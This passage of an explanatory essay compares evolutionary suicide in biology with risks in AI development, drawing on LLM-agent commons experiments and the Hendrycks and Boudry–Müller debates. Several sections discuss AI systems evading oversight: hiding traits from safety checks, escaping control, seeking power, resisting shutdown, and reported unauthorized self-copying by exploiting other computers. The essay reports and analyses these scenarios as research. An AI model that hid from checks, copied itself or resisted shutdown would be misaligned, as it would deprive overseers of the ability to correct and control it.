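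If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish stock returns to 100 tons every time. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 after one month and to 40 after two, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for everyone to take 12. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Many smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month.

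Among the four models that succeeded most often, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other. A single selfish agent could also disrupt cooperation. When a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded it to take less.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", which lengthened survival by an average of four months. However, the prompt also included the exact amount that every agent could take without shrinking the resource, so the improvement could have come from knowing that number rather than from moral reasoning. Many of the models did need help with the number, since each chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time when asked on its own. *Reproducibility Study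 of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it.

### Newer models and the option to make laws

Newer models have done better when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, changed the fishery so that agents could starve. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish per round and left the game permanently if its catch and savings fell short. In half of the runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Laws that passed then applied to them.

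The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The lake could yield 50 tons per round, and the agents needed only 35.

| Model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 |

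The totals are 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2024 because the rules differ from GovSim's. Rehm also did not test the strongest models of 2026.

The two models that always failed without laws failed for opposite reasons. Haiku agents overfished in every round and emptied the lake after an average of 2.6 rounds. Mistral Large agents never overfished, but most of them caught too little and starved while the lake was full.

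Results were far worse under scarcity. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 tons per round, enough for four agents but not five. Without laws, no run avoided starvation, and only 20% had any agents left at the end. With laws, one run in 40 avoided starvation.

The agents often proposed laws that would remove some members to save the rest, but passed only 3.4% of them. Rehm then held repeated votes on one such law and varied what the voters saw. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named who would be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot didn't show it. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so most of them had understood the law.

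Letting the models reason longer raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, partly because they passed more of these laws. A starting reserve of 100 tons also raised the share to 27.5%, but usually kept all five agents alive. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised it to only 15%.

Other recent work also points to coordination and institutions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that take too much from a shared energy reserve and harm themselves by doing so, and it treats this as a failure to coordinate. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups did best when they elected a leader's policy, and they most often elected agents oriented toward the group's reward.

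### Selection among language-model agents

In all these fisheries, the agents deliberated and no strategy spread by copying. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) added selection. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs. In each pair, one agent gives up any amount it chooses, and the other receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stay and six new ones replace the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and write their own. The process runs for ten generations.

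Everyone becomes richer if everyone gives, but an agent survives by being richer than the others. If it gives away 5 units, its partner gains 10, so the giver loses 15 units relative to that partner. Giving therefore helps an agent survive only if other agents reward it, for example by giving more to those who have been generous.

Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average wealth declined over the generations in all five runs with GPT-4o. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several runs cooperation rose and then crashed. When agents could spend some of their own wealth to reduce another's as a punishment, Claude agents became richer on average, but Gemini agents punished so often that they became much poorer.

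This selection was only partly blind, because the newcomers reasoned about the game before they revised the survivors' advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. The trends could therefore reflect how each model revises strategies rather than which strategies win. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this with a comparison condition without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them.

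Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated reasoning from selection more clearly in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three models write strategies as computer code, with instructions to favor either the group or themselves. In a simulated population of 512, users then tended to copy the model and instruction of others who earned more. The models reasoned when they wrote the strategies, but the copying took no account of the group's future.

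In one of their games, each user can harvest a shared resource at a restrained rate or at double that rate. The next table, calculated from the published equations, shows what happens over 20 rounds if one user always harvests at the double rate and the others never do.

| Group size | Each user's total if all show restraint | Heavy user's total | Each other user's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 23 |
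| 64 | 40 | 79 | 39 |

In a group of four, the heavy user gains little because it bears a quarter of the damage. In a group of 64, it nearly doubles its total, and each of the others loses very little. But if everyone harvests at the double rate, the resource is gone after one round, and each user gets a total of 4.

The simulation results fit this reasoning. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with the instruction to favor the group, and their earnings from the resource were 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, the figures were 19% and 15%. Small groups differ more from one another by chance, so some contain only restrained users, who do well enough for others to copy them.

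Selection may not explain the whole difference, because some strategies also did poorly in large groups. Even when all 64 users had Gemini strategies written to favor the group, they reached only about 50%. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), cooperative tendencies survived selection in populations of 12. That study used both a smaller population and a different method of selection, so it is unclear which explains the better outcome.

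In the large groups, selection destroyed the resource but not the population, because there were always 512 users, however little they earned. Vallinder and Hughes likewise always had 12 agents. In Rehm's fishery the agents could starve, but they didn't reproduce, so selection couldn't act on them. A closer test of evolutionary suicide would need agents that copy themselves only when they have harvested enough.

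### Programs that copy themselves

Self-copying programs are closer to organisms because they reproduce without anyone scoring them. In Tierra, a system that Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, programs compete for memory and processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes parasites that evolved there. They lack the code for copying themselves, so they reproduce by running a neighbor's copying code.

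Tierra parasites resemble the cheaters in the bacterial cultures. If they replaced every program that had working copying code, the parasites could not reproduce. But there seems to be no well-documented case in which parasitism, or any other trait favored by selection, destroyed a whole population of self-copying programs. The review *Models of Extinction* describes how long individual types of program lasted in Tierra, but a type can disappear while the population survives.

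Populations did die out in Avida, a similar system. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) reports that 47 of 100 populations of ten programs went extinct, compared with one of 100 populations of 20 and none with 30 or more. The programs had grown long and accumulated harmful mutations until they produced only offspring that couldn't survive. This is closer to mutational meltdown than to evolutionary suicide, since larger populations avoided extinction.

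The lack of cases is only weak evidence that selection can't destroy such populations, because these systems lack one of the main causes of collapse in the biological models. Programs that use a lot of processor time now don't reduce the amount available later.

### Different reasons for the same collapse

These simulations can't show how often real systems collapse, because their designers chose the conditions. If Perolat and colleagues had let apples regrow on bare ground, no patch could have been lost for the rest of a game. In Rehm's fishery, changing the size of the lake turned frequent success into almost certain failure. The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions within one set of rules, such as large and small groups, or agents that can and can't talk.

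The remedy for a collapse depends on its cause. A bacterium that stops making a shared enzyme can't foresee that its population will starve. Many of the models in GovSim failed because they misjudged how much they could safely take, and telling them the limit often helped. Rehm's agents often wrote a law that could have saved most of the group, then voted it down. Better forecasts alone wouldn't have prevented this, but more reasoning, a reserve or a different ballot could change the result.

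These remedies work only if agents use information or arguments when they choose what to do. If users copy whoever earns more, even an accurate forecast will not stop the higher-earning strategies from spreading unless it changes the payoffs or the rule for copying. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of population. Its rule-based agents copy strategies with higher payoffs, while its language-model agents propose norms in words and vote on them. A warning can influence such a vote.

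## What do these cases prove about danger without desire?

A driving gene can empty a cage of flies, although genes want nothing and no fly gains from the result. Cases like this support an argument about AI that has four steps:

1. Natural selection has no desires and represents no goal.
2. Selection has driven populations to extinction.
3. So a process can cause a catastrophe without wanting anything.
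4. So showing that an AI system has no desires does not show that it is safe.

The argument is a reply to the claim that a computer program can't be dangerous because it doesn't want anything. It leaves open whether AI systems have desires.

### Yudkowsky's essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, set out the biological part of the argument in an influential November 2007 essay, *Evolving to Extinction*. Its main claim is that evolution doesn't work for the good of the species. Evolution changes how common genes are, and a gene can spread whether or not it helps the species.

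The essay starts with the sex ratio. Suppose each mother in one group has two sons and two daughters, while each mother in another has one son and three daughters. The second group will have 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. But members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average, so selection brings the ratio back toward equality. Selection slows the group's growth in this example, but it doesn't lead to extinction.

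In two of the other examples the species does die out, but from an outside cause. One is a "Frodo gene" that makes its carriers sacrifice themselves to save the species. The gene becomes rarer every time it works, so eventually no carriers are left to stop the next threat. The other is a gene complex that copies DNA perfectly. It spreads because it spares its carriers' offspring from harmful mutations, while their descendants can still gain useful mutations by mating with individuals that lack it. Once every member of the species has the complex, no new mutations arise, so the species can't adapt to an ice age and dies out. Strictly speaking, these are failures to adapt, although selection removed the means of adapting.

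The essay's mouse example comes closest to evolutionary suicide, but its genetics are wrong. It describes a gene on the Y chromosome of some mice that makes all their offspring male, and suggests that selection between groups keeps the gene rare. This combines Hamilton's driving Y chromosome with what biologists have proposed about the t haplotype, a real mouse driver that isn't on a sex chromosome and doesn't change the sex ratio.

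The essay adds that if mice could fly and migrated as a single population, t would spread to all of them and destroy the species. That doesn't follow. Suppose that mating is random and 90% of a male carrier's offspring inherit t. A version that kills embryos with two copies would level off with two-thirds of adults carrying it and a fifth of embryos dying. A version that only sterilizes males with two copies would leave about 64% of males sterile, but in a large population the fertile males could father the next generation. The essay's reasoning does hold for a driving Y, and Lyttle's caged flies died out in much the way it describes.

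Yudkowsky is more cautious about diseases. A virus that spreads faster by killing its host sooner might destroy itself. He thinks this has probably happened many times, but he doesn't know of a case that anyone has observed.

Yudkowsky is less cautious about group selection, and writes that the mathematics seems to make adaptations for preserving a species virtually impossible. Opinion has since become more divided. In Mindscape's *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha, a philosopher of biology, says that the idea that selection acts at several levels now has enthusiastic advocates, but that it is often unclear whether they disagree with their opponents about the facts or only about how to describe them. Even if selection between groups is stronger than Yudkowsky thought, harmful variants can still spread within a group.

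The essay never mentions AI. It ends with the dangers facing humanity and the speculation that people may fail to deal with them because everyone waits for someone else to act. The connection with AI is clearer in the book that reprints the essay. In *Minds*, an introduction to the part containing it, Bensinger suggests that people can learn about minds by using "obviously inhuman processes as a mirror", and describes Yudkowsky's approach as strongly informed by his work on AI. Neither text argues that an AI without desires could be dangerous.

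### What the four steps establish

Selection has no desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that Darwin's theory explains why organisms are well adapted without bringing in a designer. Biologists often talk about goals, but usually as a metaphor. In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson gives the example of a cactus whose "strategy" for survival is to grow spines. Okasha thinks it can be useful to treat an evolved organism as if it were an agent, but he is much more critical of treating selection itself as one, which he says often leads to confusion.

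One real case is enough to show that selection can cause extinction, and laboratory experiments provide several. The best is the fruit fly experiment in which a naturally occurring driving X chromosome wiped out some of the populations. There is no undisputed case in the wild, but that would only be a problem for the stronger claim that selection often causes extinction.

These cases refute the inference from "it has no desires" to "it is not dangerous", since one counterexample is enough. But they don't show how probable a disaster is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems with desires caused a disaster, and only one out of 1,000 without them did. Calling the second group safe would be a mistake, but lacking desires would still reduce the risk from 10% to 0.1%. The fly experiment shows only that the risk from systems without desires is not always zero.

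Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still count a lack of desires as some evidence that an AI system is safe. The argument also doesn't address other reasons for thinking the system safe, such as that it can't copy itself or that it controls nothing important. And it provides no evidence that AI systems without desires are dangerous, since most populations under selection don't destroy themselves.

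### Why earthquakes are not enough

Earthquakes kill people without wanting to, so we don't need evolutionary suicide to show that things without desires can be dangerous. The biological cases add examples of a different kind of danger, in which many small steps lead toward disaster and each step succeeds for its own reasons.

In Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model, consumers that harvest more always do better than their rivals, so selection keeps raising harvesting intensity even as the food supply is damaged. If each mutation raises intensity by 0.1, the population goes from an intensity of 1 to past the extinction threshold in 33 steps. If each step were instead the same size but in a random direction, the trait would typically take about 1,100 steps to move that far from its starting point.

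In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of danger. One is a sudden catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact. The other is that evolution might stop leading to things people value, even without such a catastrophe. Past progress is weak evidence against either danger.

Selection and forest fires are both mindless processes with a direction, and both can grow by using up what sustains them. Unlike a fire, selection can accumulate improvements. It can build complicated ways of spreading out of many small changes, as it may have done with the driving X chromosome in flies. It can also overcome obstacles, as when resistant gene variants stopped an earlier gene drive in caged mosquitoes.

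Evolutionary suicide is therefore a better comparison than an earthquake for an AI system that developers keep modifying and copying based on how well it performs. An industrial accident may be a better comparison for a system that nobody changes after release.

### Does selection maximize anything?

Biologists disagree about whether selection is a "blind optimizer", meaning something that maximizes a quantity without knowing it. Evolutionary ecologists often assume that selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify this as a general principle. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2016) separates four claims that are easy to confuse.

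| | Where evolution settles | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is stable only when its mean fitness is at a maximum, and always then | Toward higher mean fitness |
| Fitness of each individual | A population is stable only when every organism has the best available trait, and always then | Toward every organism having the best available trait |

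All four claims fail in some cases. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, also argues that none of them implies any of the others.

People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant are partly protected from malaria, but those with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose that people with no copies are 10% less likely to survive than people with one, and that people with two are 80% less likely. The variant then settles at one-ninth of all copies of the gene. Mean fitness is as high as random mating allows, but only about 20% of people are born with exactly one copy, the combination that gives the best chance of survival.

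The invented bud-eating insects are an example of the opposite. When they all eat buds, each has the best available trait given what the others do, since a lone leaf-eater would have even fewer offspring. But their mean fitness is 0.7, compared with 1 when they all ate leaves.

Mean fitness reliably rises in simple models where a single gene affects only survival, mating is random, and the success of a variant doesn't depend on how common it is. But it can fail to rise if any of these assumptions is wrong. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran published a model with two genes in which selection lowers mean fitness even though the fitness of each gene combination never changes. A combination that works well in a parent can break up when the parent reproduces, so the offspring may do worse.

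A theorem by R. A. Fisher, who also proposed runaway sexual selection, seems to show that selection raises mean fitness after all. According to the theorem, mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variance among individuals due to the average effects of their genes. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness should never fall.

The American geneticist George Price proposed the modern interpretation of the theorem in 1972. On his reading, the theorem is exactly true but covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that would happen if the average effect of each gene stayed the same. For the bud-eating insects, this part is positive, but the damage to the shrubs outweighs it, so mean fitness falls.

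Birch argues that the general principle can't be saved by attributing the positive part of the change in mean fitness to selection and the rest to the environment, because selection also causes the negative part. The claim that selection would raise mean fitness in a constant environment doesn't help either, because the bud-eaters can't spread without changing the environment.

According to Wilson, Okasha similarly finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists need evidence about the particular trait they are studying. Birch also recommends looking for conditions under which selection maximizes something, then checking whether those conditions held when a trait evolved.

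Some measure of average fitness never falls in a much wider range of cases. Roitershtein, Rastegar and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes*, prove this for any model where the next generation's mix of types depends continuously on the current mix. They consider the result an important link between Fisher's theorem and the picture of evolution as a climb toward higher fitness. But they prove only that such a measure exists, and they acknowledge that their construction isn't explicit enough to use in practice. Their model also keeps the total number of individuals fixed, so it can't show whether a population is dying out. We therefore learn very little about what selection will do by calling it an optimizer in this sense.

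In a few models, such as Parvinen and Dieckmann's models of optimizing selection, selection does maximize something more definite, but the population can still die out.

Evolutionary suicide is possible partly because selection does not reliably maximize the average number of surviving offspring. If it did, it could not turn a viable population into one that fails to replace itself. This also limits the comparison with machine learning, where developers usually choose an explicit score and adjust the system to improve it. Selection generally has no such fixed score, so "blind optimizer" describes it only loosely, but the four-step argument works just as well without that term.

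### How much did minds contribute?

Selection has no desires, but the animals it acts on may. Someone who thinks desires cause the danger could therefore blame the animals' desires for some of the extinctions. The next table ranks five cases by how much minds contributed, from least to most.

| Case | What did the damage | What minds contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving X chromosome in flies | A chromosome that kills rival sperm | Nothing to the drive itself | Five of 12 caged populations died out |
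| Cheating bacteria | Cells that don't make a shared product | Nothing, on the usual view | Some populations died out and others nearly did |
| Engineered driver in mosquitoes | A gene that copies itself and sterilizes females | People designed it to destroy populations | All six treated populations died out |
| Male lizards | Males that injure females while mating | The males pursue mates, and may want to | Researchers projected extinction but did not observe it |
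| Language models in a fishery | Agents that catch too many fish | The agents reason and talk | Many runs exhausted the fish |

Driving genes are the clearest case of danger without desire. Wilson reports Okasha's view that genes show neither goal-directed behavior nor flexible responses to their surroundings. The flies have brains, but the driving gene gets its advantage when sperm form, regardless of what the flies want.

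Bacteria are a slightly less clear case because they sense and respond to their surroundings. Some biologists and philosophers hold that every organism pursues goals, even without a nervous system. In one version of this view, neither natural selection nor the workings of the body can explain such agency. *Biological agency* rejects that version as theoretically unsound. But even if bacteria do have goals, the cheaters spread because they saved the resources needed to make an enzyme, without any goal of destroying the population.

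The lizards are much weaker evidence. Males may harm females partly because they want to mate, although selection made such males common. The language models are the weakest evidence, because they can describe and compare plans, and researchers disagree about whether this amounts to wanting something. An argument about danger without desire should therefore rely only on the flies and bacteria, even though the lizards and language models seem to behave more like an AI system.

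### Harm to oneself and harm to bystanders

In evolutionary suicide, the population that evolves is also the one that dies out, but people who worry about AI are usually afraid that AI systems will harm humans. A group of AI systems might destroy itself without harming people, or harm people while continuing to multiply.

Biology has many examples of organisms harming others. Tuberculosis bacteria kill more than a million people a year without wanting anything. A young cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?* gives the more traditional explanation, that the behavior evolved through an arms race between the cuckoo and its host, though one could also say that the cuckoo wants all the food for itself. Bensinger mentions an imagined technological example, "grey goo", in which tiny robots designed to copy themselves outcompete living things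 and consume the Earth's available matter.

These are better comparisons for the usual worry about AI than evolutionary suicide is. Harm to others can also be harder to stop, because it doesn't necessarily cut off what the process depends on.

Evolutionary suicide still tells us something about harm to others. If selection doesn't spare even the population it acts on, there is no reason to expect it to spare anyone else. But this applies to AI only with a further premise:

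5. The AI system affects something that people need, and neither its own needs nor human control will stop it before it does serious damage.

This premise is about power and control, not desires. A chess program doesn't meet it because the program affects almost nothing people need, while a program that runs a power grid might meet it even if it is much simpler. People can also choose which systems to build and turn off the ones that cause harm, whereas the leaf-eating insects had no such control over the bud-eaters. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks natural selection is already shaping AI, disagrees with his critics partly over whether competition between AI systems or their developers weakens this control.

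### Does large-scale harm require planning?

Someone can accept that mindless processes cause harm and still think that a catastrophe for humanity would require goals. Flies can't notice that a driving gene is spreading, and bacteria can't remove the cheaters, but people can notice a threat and remove it. An AI system would have to overcome many different human defenses, including unfamiliar ones. It might need to gather resources, hide its actions and prevent people from turning it off. A system with no goals would have no reason to do any of this, so people could stop it as soon as they saw the damage.

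The gene drives provide some support for this view. The engineered driver destroyed every mosquito population that received it, while the natural driving X chromosome destroyed fewer than half of the fly populations, even when females were limited to one mate. The comparison is rough because the drivers and species differ, but the engineers' foresight clearly helped. They could anticipate resistance and choose a target that made it less likely, which selection can't do.

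People who write about AI risk also often assume that the AI has goals. Bensinger describes Yudkowsky's research on "Friendly AI" as a search for ways to make an advanced system's preferences match human ones. A system without preferences would not have that particular problem.

Selection has to work by trial and error, as the reply says, while a planner could succeed on the first attempt. Selection can overcome an unforeseen defense, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but usually only after the defense has killed huge numbers of them. It is therefore most dangerous when there are many copies, each failure is only a minor setback, and new variants appear faster than people can respond. An AI system that exists in a few copies and changes only when its developers approve an update is far from meeting these conditions. If it also has no goals, a large-scale attack on humanity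 is hard to imagine, although an accident is still possible.

But even if large-scale harm requires goals, it may not require desires. Most people use "desire" to mean something that is felt. A system can have a goal in a weaker sense if it keeps steering toward the same result and changes its behavior when something gets in the way. Few people think a chess program wants to win, yet it answers each new defense with another line of attack. So showing that an AI system feels nothing doesn't show that it can't plan. To argue that the system is safe because it has no goals, someone would have to test whether it finds another route to the same result when they block the first one.

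## Does AI development meet the conditions under which selection destroys?

Five conditions recur in the cases where selection destroyed a population:

1. Variants pass on their traits when they multiply.
2. A trait gives its bearer an advantage over rivals.
3. The damage from the trait falls on everyone, including rivals that lack it.
4. The population can lose viability abruptly, while the trait is still an advantage.
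5. Nothing that can foresee the loss is able to stop the trait from spreading.

All five hold in Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model, while a driving Y chromosome can destroy a population without the abrupt loss.

The conditions could apply to AI systems, which people copy, modify and keep or drop. They could also apply to the developers who compete to build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If harmful AI systems spread, the victims would be people, and the systems might go on multiplying. This would resemble a disease more than evolutionary suicide. Competition between developers is the closer match because, if it ends in disaster, the developers would be among the victims, as they depend on the same society as everyone else.

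### Copying and competition

AI systems clearly pass on their traits. A copied model is identical to the original, and a new version usually inherits methods and data from the previous one. But *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Boudry and Friederich, points out that AI developers also borrow from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Lines of descent then mix, and the slow accumulation of small changes matters less than it does in animals.

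Successful AI developers grow, failed ones close, and the rest imitate whatever seems to have worked, but developers don't reproduce. Boudry and Friederich count growth without clear reproduction, as in empires, as a marginal case of natural selection. This kind of selection could still spread a harmful practice. If one firm gains customers by shortening its safety tests, others can do the same within weeks.

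*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment in which selection among AI agents spread a trait that nobody wanted. In each run, 20 agents had to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. They all used the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

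In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the most profitable agents. A third version had no payments and removed agents at random.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
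|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain why accuracy collapsed in the second market. At first, an average agent in that market lost about 209 units per round, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents whose prompts told them to answer without showing their work used fewer tokens and lasted longer, but they usually got the answer wrong. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding prompt.

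The agents didn't know the payment rules and never learned how well they had done, so they could not have been trying to exploit the market. However, the market paid full price for useless answers. Customers would rarely do that if they could check the answers, so the experiment is most relevant to work that customers can't easily judge. It also used only one model, and the researchers had adjusted some of the settings in a pilot. Without selection, the change was not statistically significant, but its direction suggests that rewording alone doesn't explain the collapse.

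### Who bears the damage?

A developer can gain by putting everyone at risk. Suppose that dropping a safeguard earns a firm an extra $1 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. If the firm would have to pay $20 billion of the damage, its expected cost is $0.2 billion, so it gains $0.8 billion on average. The expected loss to everyone else is $9.8 billion in total. The incentive would disappear if the firm had to pay at least $100 billion, but a firm worth less than that couldn't pay it.

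An accident that killed everyone would also kill an AI developer's owners and staff, so they have a strong reason to avoid it. They may still misjudge the risk. If ten developers, none of them reckless, each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will go ahead.

Selection among AI systems could harm mainly people. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, AI systems and humans use some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. This conclusion assumes that people fail to remove the copies.

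### Sudden and gradual loss of control

People could abruptly lose control of software that copies itself. Suppose ten copies escape, and each makes an average of 0.9 new copies before someone deletes it. They produce about 90 more copies in total and then die out. If a small improvement raises the average to 1.1, the number of copies grows by 10% per generation and passes 1,000 within 50 generations. Epidemics have the same kind of threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to cross it, and better defenses would raise the capability required.

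The loss could also be gradual. People might hand over one decision after another until turning off the AI systems would cut off their electricity or their pay. This wouldn't need a threshold, because systems that harm bystanders could keep their advantage even as the bystanders decline.

Bostrom describes a gradual process of this kind in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He considers a future in which digital minds can copy themselves and compete freely. Much of what people value, such as play, art and love, takes time and resources that a competitor could use to grow. Minds that gave these things up might outcompete those that kept them. In another of his scenarios, minds hand over their mental functions to more efficient programs until nobody is left who has experiences. In both cases, complex economic activity would continue, but what people care about would be lost.

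A small advantage in growth is enough for one group to overtake another if it lasts. Suppose minds that only work increase their resources by 6% a year, while those that also play increase theirs by 5%. If the first group starts with 1% of all resources, it will have half after about 485 years. If the rates were monthly, this would take about 40 years. The result would be different if play made minds more inventive, or if law protected the resources of those who grew more slowly.

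Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. He argues that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy could do this, because anyone who held back alone would lose ground to those who didn't.

In 2023, Hendrycks applied a similar argument to AI systems that companies and armies might soon use. His argument has two main premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Competition between companies and between militaries weakens the safety measures that might otherwise direct the process.
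2. Natural selection tends to favor selfishness, by which he means behavior that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Altruism evolves in limited circumstances, such as among relatives or partners who can repay each other, and he doubts that these would protect humans from advanced AI.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that humans could lose control if those systems are also more intelligent. In one of his examples, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. It may therefore perform better, and competition would encourage other firms to use similar agents.

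Hendrycks makes a good case that some form of selection will act on AI, but the conditions he relies on don't determine which traits will spread. In the simulated market, selection made agents either careful or useless, depending on what the market charged for.

### Breeding or wild evolution?

Boudry and Friederich accept that selection acts on AI systems, but they compare it to domestication, in which people control animals' reproduction. Many breeds of dog became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. This process involved variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, as evolution in the wild does, but it favored the opposite of selfishness.

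AI developers similarly decide which models to train, release and withdraw. They can choose which behaviors training rewards, and they can penalize a harmful trait once they can detect it. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no good reason to expect selection by developers to produce selfish AI by default.

By their definition, a domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army could select AI weapons for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and competed over many generations, they might come to seek power and resist being turned off.

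They answer the worry about competition by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while firms and countries competed. Passengers want safe flights, and a serious accident can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Regulators in both industries also set strict standards.

These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but they are less reassuring about harm to bystanders. Airline passengers have a reason to choose safe airlines because their own lives are at risk. An AI company's customers might prefer a cheap and capable system even if it puts other people at risk. Protecting those people would then depend more on regulation.

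Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has many more uses and can fail in many more ways. They also acknowledge that developers don't fully understand how their systems work, but note that breeders had the same problem before modern genetics. Some breeding experiments went wrong, as when potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but this didn't make breeding blind.

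A capable AI system might understand how its developers select and hide any traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the argument is circular. Their reply works against the claim that evolution would create a selfish planner, but it is weaker against undesirable behavior that happens to pass a test, because such behavior requires no prior motive. The silent calculators in the token market, for example, weren't hiding anything, but their prompts still spread because nobody was checking their answers.

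### How breeding could fail

In an April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems reproduce on their own. They worry most that the first could turn into the second.

Animal breeders usually selected for traits, such as more wool or milk, that didn't make animals harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, which the team thinks will make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Imperfect control would then select for systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

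Suppose one of 1,000 AI variants can hide from a safety check that removes 90% of the others. After each check, developers copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. The hidden variant's share rises to about 1% after one check, 9% after two and 50% after three. If the check removed only half of the others, reaching 50% would take about ten rounds. A stricter check therefore speeds up the spread of any variant that can evade it. But unlike doctors treating an infection, developers can discard all 1,000 variants and start again with a different check.

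Boudry argued against the team's warning in a commentary and in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In the article, he agrees that evolution deserves more attention in debates about AI but thinks the danger is further off than the team does. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Developers judge complex systems by their behavior, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

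Testing cannot rule out rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. More tests without a failure would lower this upper bound, but only if the system behaves the same way in use as in tests.

Müller and colleagues also cite two preprints reporting that AI systems have copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying didn't result from evolution. Copies evolve only if they have heritable differences that affect how well they spread. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses lack such variation. The preprints are therefore evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, which evolution requires, but not that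 uncontrolled evolution has begun.

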